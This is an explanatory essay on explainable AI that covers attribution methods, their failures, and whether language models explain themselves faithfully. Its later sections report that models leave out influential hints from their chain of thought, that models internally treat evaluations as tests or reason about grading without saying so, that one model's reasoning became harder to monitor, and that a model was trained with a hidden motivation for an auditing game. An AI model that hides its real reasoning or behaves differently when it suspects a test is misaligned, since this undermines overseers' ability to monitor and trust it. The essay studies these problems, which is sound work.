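In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In its simplest example, the researchers set all the parameters of BERT, a language model, at random. They then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for internal activity that correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. They found some, although the usual correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove these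 correlations.

A harder case involves probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as sentiment, from a network's internal activity. If it succeeds, they may conclude that the network has learned to represent that property. The usual standard of success is beating a random guess. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets a higher one, which is beating the same kind of probe on copies of the network with random parameters. With B random copies, the p-value is

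p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

The researchers used 100 copies, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or about 0.01. They repeated the comparison for three properties:

- **Sentiment:** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies.
- **Parts of speech:** Only the middle layers of the trained BERT did significantly better than the random copies.
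- **Geography:** Probes tried to recover the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model called Pythia-160m. The model's representations of the words, before any further processing, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than that.

An untrained network can pass these tests because it still receives real words. Its random layers scramble the information without destroying it, and a probe can recover much of it. The sentiment experiment therefore could not separate what BERT had learned from what was already in the sentences, so its result does not show that BERT fails to represent sentiment.

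The geography result is encouraging for the field because the finding survived a test that could have overturned it. According to the paper, 20 random copies are enough to reach a p-value just below 0.05, so the test need not take much computation. It requires access to the model's parameters, which a hospital will not have if it sends its scans to a vendor's server.

### When methods disagree

A user who cannot test any single explanation might run several methods and hope they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods in their work at US companies, and 22 said they almost always applied more than one to the same output. Twenty-one had often found that the methods disagreed. One data scientist described a loan denial where a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

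The interviewees mostly ignored differences in the raw numbers, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. If two lists of five share four features but only one is in the same position in both, feature agreement is 0.8 and rank agreement is 0.2.

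The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on models trained with four datasets. One network predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from only seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. On a classifier of news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. Sampling noise is unlikely to account for much of the disagreement, because the researchers ran the sampling methods until the explanations stopped changing or used far more samples than earlier work recommended.

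The methods agreed both most and least on images. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which worked with whole regions of each image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.001 between two methods that worked with single pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

The researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, to see how they chose between them. Participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time when it disagreed with another method. They chose Gradient×Input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value, 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition.

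Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven had a personal rule for choosing a method and five had no clear way to decide, which together make up the paper's 86%. Only two proposed measuring faithfulness. The sample is far too small for a reliable percentage, but the answers are worrying because these people had technical training. People who choose the explanation that matches their intuition are choosing by plausibility. For example, a user who expects a defendant's prior convictions to matter most would tend to reject an explanation that exposed a model's reliance on race.

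Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. In the previous section, the two sets of Shapley values for the loan applicant disagreed about feature B, and both were correct. Users who know which question each method addresses can sometimes resolve the disagreement, but other users have no reason to prefer either explanation.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

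Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some methods would still fail in some cases even if they ran perfectly. The proof covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline data. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's contribution.

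The theorem concerns users who want to know how a model would respond if one feature changed by a limited amount. A loan applicant might ask whether a slightly higher income would raise her score. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value.
- Some of the baseline data lie outside the range of changes that she is asking about.
- The model may be any member of a class rich enough to include the necessary piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

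Under these assumptions, no way of interpreting a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to distinguish between two possible answers to her question better than random guessing.

To see why, suppose a model has one feature, the applicant's income, which is 1 on some scale. The baseline income is 0, and the model outputs 0.7 at 1 and 0.2 at 0. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. One such model might rise steadily from 0.2 to 0.7 and keep rising, while another might climb to 0.9 at an income of 0.8 and be falling when it reaches 0.7 at an income of 1. Both give income an attribution of 0.5, but earning a little more would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second. Because of linearity, the same problem arises in models that add up many such features.

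An attribution of zero is also unreliable as evidence that a model ignores a feature. In the two-feature loan model, a zero under independent drawing did mean that the model ignored B, but only because the model was so simple. In general, a model can give the same output at the baseline and at the applicant's income even if its output changes steeply in between. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study that used Shapley values close to zero to identify which eligibility rules for clinical trials had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment, but this inference is not valid in general.

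The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed for every model in the class, so it describes the worst case. The attributions for a particular model may still be reasonably reliable. However, in experiments on eight standard datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the methods can also fail in practice. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, which are reliable for very small changes, or to linear models, which most methods explain correctly.

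A simple alternative is for the applicant, or somebody acting for her, to query the model repeatedly with slightly different incomes and see how the score changes. Bilodeau and colleagues report that this can outperform many complex methods once the user has a definite question. It also avoids much of the double black-box problem, because people can understand a list of incomes and scores without training in game theory.

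More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argued that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. A complete ranking here is one that orders every pair of features. The previous section's two loan models, one using only A and the other only B, are equally accurate because A and B always match, so a lender who retrains may end up with either. A faithful ranking puts A first for one model and B first for the other, so the order can flip when the lender retrains. A ranking that never flips must be unfaithful to one of the models or decline to order A and B. The researchers checked their proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. This rules out errors in the logic, but the theorem's assumptions could still fit real data badly.

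### Requiring agreement and robustness

Schuster and Boge accept that the correct explanation is usually unavailable and propose two consistency requirements in its place. Explanatory robustness concerns several methods that have the same goal. They should give the same explanation of the same output, and different explanations of different outputs. Explanation method robustness concerns a single method, which should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. The demand for similarity can be written as

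if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

where z₁ and z₂ are two inputs with their outputs, X(z) is the explanation of z, and d′ and d measure how far apart the cases and the explanations are. The thresholds ε and δ depend on the context. Schuster and Boge would have researchers check each method separately, and compare explanations only from the methods that pass.

Known failures fit this scheme. Guided BackProp breaks the rule about different cases because it gave nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one. Schuster and Boge cite an experiment in which other saliency methods broke the rule about similar cases. A constant shift in the input data altered several kinds of map but left the network's predictions unchanged.

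Agreement is not enough without these checks on each method, because methods can share a flaw. In the experiments by Krishna and colleagues, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which is itself an average of gradients. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on images, and both fit linear models to copies of an image with the same regions removed. Agreement between such similar methods adds little evidence. Developers can also increase agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them more often.

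Also testing for robustness helps, but all the methods may still be wrong together. For the capped network in the previous section, the gradient map is blank when both suspicious patches are at full strength, and so is the LIME map if the neighbourhood is narrow. Both methods also give blank maps for slightly different scans of the same kind, and both mark the patch in a scan that has only a single faint one. The two methods are consistent with themselves and with each other, but a radiologist would be mistaken to conclude from the blank maps that the patches play no part in the score.

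Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistent explanations can still be wrong, and they offer their requirements as a minimum. Their study is conceptual and includes no experiments. They leave open how well meeting the requirements predicts a correct explanation, and suggest testing this on benchmarks where the correct explanation is known. Their condition that the methods share a goal may also be hard to apply, because two charts labelled "SHAP values" can address different questions.

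### Which methods suit which purpose

The same explanation method can do well on one test and badly on another, so the test results do not support a single verdict on these methods.

| Method | Randomised networks (Adebayo and colleagues) | Planted objects (Yona and Greenfeld) | Predicting the effect of changing a feature (Bilodeau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Pass | Pass | Reliable for very small changes |
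| Grad-CAM | Pass | Not tested | Not covered by the theorem |
| Guided BackProp | Fail | Pass | Not covered by the theorem |
| Integrated Gradients | Mixed | Not tested | No guarantee of beating a guess |
| SHAP | Not tested | Not tested | No guarantee of beating a guess |

A developer who suspects that her network relies on a stray mark has reason to start with plain gradients or Grad-CAM. If the map highlights the mark, she can erase it from the images and see whether the network's scores change. With this check, a misleading map wastes some of her time but need not lead her to a false conclusion.

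SHAP suits someone who wants to divide up the difference between one applicant's score and the average score, which is what completeness guarantees. An applicant who wants to improve her score would do better with repeated queries. The radiologist wants to know why the model gave this scan its score, and no result in the table establishes that a red patch shows the reason. Whoever controls a model can also make its explanations misleading, so a developer's own good test results should not fully reassure an outsider.

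### Testing and documentation before use

Developers could reduce much of the uncertainty by testing a method on their own model before giving it to users. They could run the engineer's planted-mark test from the first section, or compare the method's explanations with those it gives for randomised copies of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers routinely report such comparisons, along with the uncertainty of each explanation and the scope of their claims.

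A better experiment can settle a question that more data of the same kind cannot. Suppose a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One researcher claims that only A matters. She switches B off, finds that every output stays the same, and considers her claim confirmed. A colleague who claims that only B matters gets the same result by switching A off. Repeating these tests on more inputs won't show who is right. But if they force A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the claim that only B matters. Forcing B to 1 refutes the claim about A in the same way, so both units matter.

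Documentation addresses the hidden settings described in the previous section. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use feature attributions. They trace many disagreements and failures to five choices that different methods make:

- what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the reference to which the method compares the input;
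- the path between the reference and the input;
- the distribution of altered copies, which determines what counts as nearby;
- the quantity that the method passes back through the layers of a network.

Each method depends on at least one of the five, but none involves all of them. Sarpong and Commey found no such checklist in the ten earlier surveys they compared with their own work.

A statistician could learn from a completed checklist which version of SHAP produced a chart, and therefore which question the chart addresses, but not whether the explanation is faithful. The checklist would mean little to the radiologist. A short statement of how often the method had found planted marks in prostate scans would probably be more useful to her, but somebody would first have to run that test.

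Such tests are far from routine. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, cite a review of 512 XAI articles in which almost 60% included no evaluation and only 8% included a qualitative evaluation with experts in the relevant field. In another review they cite, of over 300 papers, 20% had evaluated their methods with users. These figures measure different things, and an evaluation with users may show whether people like an explanation but not whether it is faithful. Some of the articles with no evaluation may have applied well-known methods that other researchers had already tested. But Guided BackProp's results have varied with the task, so a good result on handwritten digits is weak evidence of how a method will perform on prostate scans.

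## Are language models that explain themselves or other models a new black box?

Some explanation methods are themselves neural networks, so the phrase "double black box" applies to them literally. A language model, a network trained to continue text, can give reasons for its own answers. Researchers also use language models to describe what happens inside other networks and to put explanation charts into words.

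### A model's account of its own answer

Suppose the radiologist types the findings from a scan into a chatbot and asks for the most likely diagnosis, with reasons. The chatbot gives a diagnosis and lists three findings that support it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that such a list explains nothing about the model. The model generates the reasons, which he calls "outputs like any other", the same way it generated the diagnosis, by predicting one word after another. It has no access to the parameters and intermediate calculations behind the diagnosis, so in his view the reasons cannot reflect them, even if the user asks for the diagnosis and reasons in a single request.

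His example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They tried to check the citations by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real.

Sarkar still sees a use for these texts because they can prompt users to think critically about the answer. The radiologist can judge whether the three findings support the diagnosis, whatever role they played in the model's calculations. A red patch on a heat map gives her much less to evaluate. But a good argument for a diagnosis isn't necessarily a faithful account of how the model reached it, and Sarkar wants chatbots to display a disclaimer that makes this distinction clear.

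He goes too far in calling a faithful account theoretically impossible. When a model explains an answer it gave earlier in the same conversation, it computes each new word partly from intermediate values for the earlier words, so some trace of how it reached the answer may be available. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which models explained their own computations better than a different model could, and another in which models could sometimes name a concept that researchers had injected into their calculations. Neither finding shows that the reasons an ordinary chatbot gives are faithful, but together they mean that the question has to be settled by experiment.

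Whether a model gives its reasons before or after its answer also matters. Reasoning models, which became common after Sarkar wrote, produce a long written working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They compute the answer partly from this text, so it can influence the answer in a way that reasons added afterwards cannot.

### The hint test

Researchers who want to check a chain of thought lack a correct explanation to compare it with, as they do with heat maps. They can get around this by planting one reason themselves:

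1. They ask the model a set of multiple-choice questions and record its answers.
2. They ask the same questions again with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how often the written reasoning for those questions mentions the hint.

Suppose the hint changes the model's answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and the model's reasoning mentions the hint on 50 of those 200. The score is 50/200, or 25%. The other 800 questions don't count because the hint didn't change the answer, so there was no reason to mention it. Researchers also have to allow for chance, since a model's answers vary from run to run and a few of the 200 would have changed without the hint.

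In a clinic, the hint could be a referring doctor's note saying that she suspects cancer. If the note sways the model towards a cancer diagnosis but the model's reasoning lists only findings from the scan, the radiologist will think the diagnosis is an independent second opinion when it partly repeats the referring doctor's suspicion.

According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can rationalise answers they derived from superficial cues in the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether reasoning models mention the hints they use. On average across several kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

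Models without a separate reasoning stage seem to explain themselves less faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models, including R1, were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. That comparison used only one kind of hint, which exploits a model's tendency to agree with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistent answers to paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. A model that answers yes to both, with a different argument each time, has probably fitted at least one argument to an answer it was going to give anyway. Reasoning models were more faithful in this study too, though not entirely.

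*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* also reports an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. The objection applies more strongly to good scores than to bad ones. If the reasoning leaves out a hint that changed the answer, we can tell that it is incomplete without inspecting the network. But reasoning that mentions the hint could still be unfaithful in other places.

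### When written reasoning is informative

An incomplete account can still be useful. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, the model was not relying on the part that changed. The researchers also replaced the reasoning with a row of full stops, which gives the model extra steps of computation but no content. Accuracy did not improve, so the benefit of reasoning in these experiments apparently came from the words.

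The same study found that smaller models often reasoned more faithfully than larger ones, and that models were less faithful on easier versions of an addition task. This may be because a model that can reach an answer without writing anything down doesn't depend on what it writes. That would also help explain the low scores on the hint test, since a model can adopt an option that somebody has marked for it without any working. To solve a problem with twenty steps, however, a model may need to write out a lot of working, which should then contain much of the real computation. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defend a similar position in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (2025).

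This is better news for a developer watching for elaborate misbehaviour than for the radiologist. The influences she most needs to know about, such as a referring doctor's suspicion or a patient's age, are simple enough for a model to use without writing about them. She may not even see the chain of thought, because many products show only the answer or a summary. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about this divergence between open-weight models' reasoning and their final answers.

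Developers also cannot count on written reasoning staying informative. *Lie to Me* describes work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how useful the reasoning is for overseeing the model. Reasoning can appear faithful and still leave out key factors, and monitorability varies sharply between model families. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

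### Describing one network with another

A model's own account may omit what matters, so researchers can try to examine its internal workings instead. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 for part of this work. They showed it passages of text marked with how strongly a single neuron in the older GPT-2 had responded to each word, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's responses to text from the description alone, and the description scored higher the more closely these predictions matched the actual responses. Only about 1,000 of roughly 307,000 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is a perfect match.

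A single neuron usually has no simple meaning, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* interprets features, which are patterns that a separate network extracts from many neurons at once. There can be millions of features, far too many for people to describe by hand, so language models write the descriptions and help score them.

Newer methods directly describe activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes, layer by layer, for each word it processes. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues started from a copy of the model they wanted to explain, called the target. They wrote a prompt with a few placeholder symbols, added the target's activations at those positions, and followed them with a question, such as whether the original text was positive.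 They trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions the target had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted the words just before or after those that produced the activations.

A natural language autoencoder works without any questions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pair of networks, both adapted from the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training adjusts both to minimise

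‖h − ĥ‖², where z = verbaliser(h) and ĥ = reconstructor(z)

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Nobody tells the verbaliser what a good description looks like. The idea is that if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the text alone, the text must contain much of the information that was in the activation.

When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model had chosen the word "rabbit" in advance. In tests of whether the model would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions contained signs 16% of the time that it was treating the situation as a test, although its written reasoning never mentioned this. The figure was 26% for problems from a popular coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*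 (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reports cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 where the model appeared to reason about how it would be graded, though neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading.

These findings suggest that the written reasoning of newer models omits things too. However, the evidence comes from an oracle, a network that is as opaque as the one it describes. Even its makers cannot follow how it reaches an answer, as they could with LIME or SHAP. Karvonen and colleagues call their approach "black-box interpretability" for this reason. They add that the oracle often guesses wrongly, and that it answers even when its confidence is low because they did not train it to express uncertainty.

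### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Suppose a target model is given a text about an invented person called Ingrid Larsen, and a describing model correctly reports from the target's activations that she is Norwegian. The describing model may have found her nationality in those activations. But it may have recovered only her name and inferred the rest, because it learned in its own training that people with such names tend to be Norwegian. In that case, the description would not show whether the target contains any information about her nationality.

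In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities. They call information privileged if a person can get it from a model's internals but not by reading the model's input or prompting the model. They tested two earlier methods, the untrained Patchscopes and the trained Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Activation oracles build on LIT.

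The researchers began with a benchmark that earlier work had used to show that such methods succeed, which asks for facts such as a country's currency. With activations from the model Llama 3, LIT was right 64% of the time on average. Llama 3 also scored 64% when given only the original text and the question. With a second model, Ministral, reading the text scored 68% and LIT scored 61%. The researchers then trained another network to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answered the questions from the reconstruction. This matched LIT on most of the tasks. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether a describer reads the target's knowledge or recovers the input and answers the question itself.

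For a harder test, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of fictional people. In one set, each person's nationality and tastes matched stereotypes about their name. A second set shuffled these attributes among the people, and a third used made-up names and attributes. The describers had not seen any of the biographies. The table compares their accuracy on one question, the person's country, with that of a model that saw only the text.

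| What the target had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled attributes | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT scores well in the first row, but its score falls sharply in the second, where stereotypes no longer help. For the targets trained on shuffled attributes, the describers' answers matched the original stereotyped attributes better than the ones the targets had learned. In the third row, the describers gave no correct answers to this question or the other five, although the researchers had confirmed that the target had learned the material.

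They also reversed the arrangement, giving the made-up biographies to the describer but not to the target. A faithful describer should have scored zero, because the target didn't contain the information. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question. Guessing may explain part of that score, since each question had ten or fewer possible answers, but the guesses also came from the describer rather than the target.

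More varied training seems to help. In Karvonen and colleagues' own version of the shuffled test, accuracy on openly available models rose from about 5% for an untrained describer to about 14% for their full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. Stereotypes could not produce this improvement, so some of the information must have come from the target models. The oracle recovered only a small part of the information in the openly available targets, which correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people when asked directly.

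Researchers also tested the oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing interpretability tool. The prompts did not contain the word, so the oracles could not have copied it. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that only prompted the secret-keeping model did better than the oracle.

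The objection also applies to Anthropic's figures on test awareness. The verbaliser is adapted from the same model as its target. If it recovers from the activations that an engineer is about to shut the model down and has left blackmail material within reach, it could itself describe the scenario as constructed, whether or not the target had registered that. The low rate in real conversations rules out a verbaliser that raises the suspicion at random, but not one that recognises tests for itself, since real conversations look less like tests.

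Anthropic's auditing game is better evidence, because the researchers knew the answer in advance. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that showed up in dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. An automated auditor tried to identify the motivation without access to the training data used to implant it. The auditor succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. Anthropic interprets these results cautiously because the game is a simplified version of the real problem.

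*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) confirms that oracles are still hard to evaluate, because a describer can match the performance of a true oracle by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that.

### What training an autoencoder rewards

Anthropic acknowledges that autoencoder descriptions can be wrong. One description claimed that the text contained phrases such as "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. A researcher can catch such an error by rereading the text, but an invented claim about the target's internal reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements, and tries to corroborate them with independent methods.

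Longer training does not solve the problem. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate at which autoencoders make false claims about the input does not decrease with training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training proceeds under the usual method, descriptions become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. Longer training therefore gives readers more reason to consult the descriptions, but also to doubt any particular sentence in them.

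The training objective may be partly responsible, because it rewards text that lets the reconstructor rebuild the activation, whether or not that text explains anything. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing point out that a verbaliser could satisfy the objective by repeating the original passage word for word. In their experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, descriptions of the model's internal work on mathematics problems improved early in training and then got worse, even while reconstruction kept improving.

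They also tried rewarding the verbaliser for claims that another language model judged true and penalising it for those judged false. Doing this briefly at the end of training substantially improved accuracy, but when they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The reward covers only claims that the judge can verify, so it doesn't directly ensure the accuracy of claims that nobody can check against the text.

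In Bazzani and Mossing's most encouraging result, Qwen3-8B had to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. It was nearly always more accurate when it read autoencoder descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. This suggests that the activations held information that the model did not put into words. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so an auditor who only wants to know when a book was written could more simply give the text to a stronger model.

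They also ran the hint test on the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When it got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether the answer changed. A language model then read the autoencoder's description and judged whether the hint had caused the error. These judgements stopped getting more accurate after the first fifth of the autoencoder's training, and none of the improvements to the method helped. One explanation they offer is that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. They cite another 2026 study, by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several methods based on activations, including autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting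 whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

This result is discouraging for the radiologist who wonders whether the referring doctor's note swayed the chatbot. The method is very elaborate, and she could instead test the note's influence by deleting it and asking again.

### Putting a chart into words

Most people who see an explanation of a model will never read its activations, but they may well see a SHAP chart with generated text beside it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested how people respond to such text. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol pictures of explanation charts and some background on each task, and had it explain the charts for readers who included non-technical users. The text adds another possible source of error, because it may misrepresent the chart, which may itself misrepresent the model.

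The researchers recruited 128 people through an online platform. Each participant went through seven scenarios, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards, with charts from SHAP, LIME, saliency maps and other methods. They saw all seven charts alone and all seven with the text, and half started with the text. After each chart, they rated two statements on a five-point scale: that they understood how the model works and that they trusted its prediction.

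| | Chart alone | Chart with text | Estimated gain | Gain in the first round only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 | 0.10 (not significant) |

The last column compares participants who had so far seen only charts without text with those who had seen only charts with text. This comparison is stricter because participants who see both versions can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. The gain in perceived understanding remains, but the gain in trust does not. However, the trust estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the full data.

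Neither rating measures actual understanding. Participants answered no questions about what the charts meant and never had to spot an error by the model or in the text. Truss and colleagues accept that the text may have helped people understand, or only sounded logical enough to create an illusion of understanding. The illusion is a real possibility, since chart readers in the experiment by Xuan and colleagues were overconfident.

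The time participants spent on each page somewhat supports the less flattering reading. The text for the circuit-board scenario is about 200 words long, which would take most people more than half a minute to read. The median participant spent 14.8 seconds on that page, including the time to give both ratings, and 16 seconds on the same page without the text. Yet this scenario produced the largest gain in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points. Many participants can't have read the whole text. They may have found the one paragraph they needed, or they may have been reassured just by seeing an explanation. In an earlier sample of 63 people, who saw explanations by an older model, participants spent nearly twice as long on the pages with text, and the gains were slightly larger.

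It is also unclear how well the participants represent lay users, since 59% said they used XAI tools at least weekly, which would be surprisingly high for the general public. Only 75 of the 128 passed all the attention and honesty checks, but their results were much the same as those of the full group. People who used XAI tools less often gained more from the text on both ratings.

According to the circuit-board text, yellow "marks regions that strongly influenced the model's defect assessment", which amounts to claiming that the heat map is faithful. GPT-5.6 Sol had only a picture and some background notes, so it could not have tested this claim against the model that inspects the boards. Without the text, a reader might have wondered what yellow meant.

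## Does an explanation method have to be transparent to be worth using?

The double black-box problem can grow into an infinite regress:

1. People should rely on an opaque system only if they have an explanation of how it reaches its outputs.
2. The method that produces the explanation is also opaque to them.
3. They therefore need an explanation of the method too, and then an explanation of whatever explains the method.

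If this argument is sound, the radiologist can never rely on her heat map, because every explanation would need its own explanation. Robbins (2025) comes close to making this argument in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, where he describes post hoc explanation as adding "an opaque process on top of an opaque process".

There are three ways to stop the regress: show that people can understand the explanation method, replace the opaque model with one they can read, or accept that they may rely on some systems without an explanation.

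### Understanding the method

An engineer can read LIME's code, follow its four steps and look up its settings, so LIME is not opaque to her, and for her the regress ends there. The linear model that LIME fits is simple enough to calculate on paper. Robbins describes post hoc methods as using a second black box to understand the first. That describes an activation oracle, which is itself a language model, more accurately than it describes LIME.

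However, understanding how a method works doesn't establish that its explanations are faithful. Anyone with the right training could follow the steps of Guided BackProp, but researchers only learned by experiment that its maps hardly changed when they scrambled the network. An opaque method can also be reliable. If an activation oracle identified planted secrets in 99 out of 100 models, a developer would have good reason to use it on a similar model, even though nobody could follow its workings. So a method doesn't have to be transparent to be worth using, but somebody has to have tested it.

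Transparency still helps readers understand what an explanation means. Someone who knows that a gradient map shows the effect of tiny changes to pixels will not take a blank map as proof that the network ignored the image.

Afroogh and colleagues doubt that an explanation can be both faithful and understandable, because a faithful account of a large network would overwhelm its readers and a simple enough one would misrepresent the network. But an explanation can become simpler by covering less. The loan applicant's list of incomes and scores, for example, is easy to read and completely accurate, though it covers only what happens when her income changes.

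### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid the regress by having developers replace black boxes with inherently interpretable models for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, such as whether to release a prisoner.

Rudin claims that explanations "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one would equal the model, and the model would then be unnecessary. Afroogh and colleagues make the same point in their argument from definitions, and the answer to both is that researchers can measure how much an explanation differs from the model. Rudin argues that even a small difference is serious. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. Users cannot tell which explanations are wrong, so they cannot trust any of them, and therefore cannot trust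 the model either.

Taken alone, this argument would also rule out readable models. A readable model that is right about 90% of patients is wrong about the other 10%, and Rudin would still let doctors use it. But a doctor who reads a rule list knows why it gave its answer, and can overrule it when the rules ignore something important about her patient, whereas an unfaithful explanation gives her a false belief about why the model gave its answer.

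The errors may also be concentrated in the cases where they do the most harm. Afroogh and colleagues note that explanation models tend to be less accurate near the boundary between two outputs, where the difficult cases are. Suppose a stand-in disagrees with the prostate network on 100 of 1,000 scans, and 60 of those are among the 120 scans with borderline scores. The stand-in then misrepresents the network's output on half of the scans where a radiologist most needs help.

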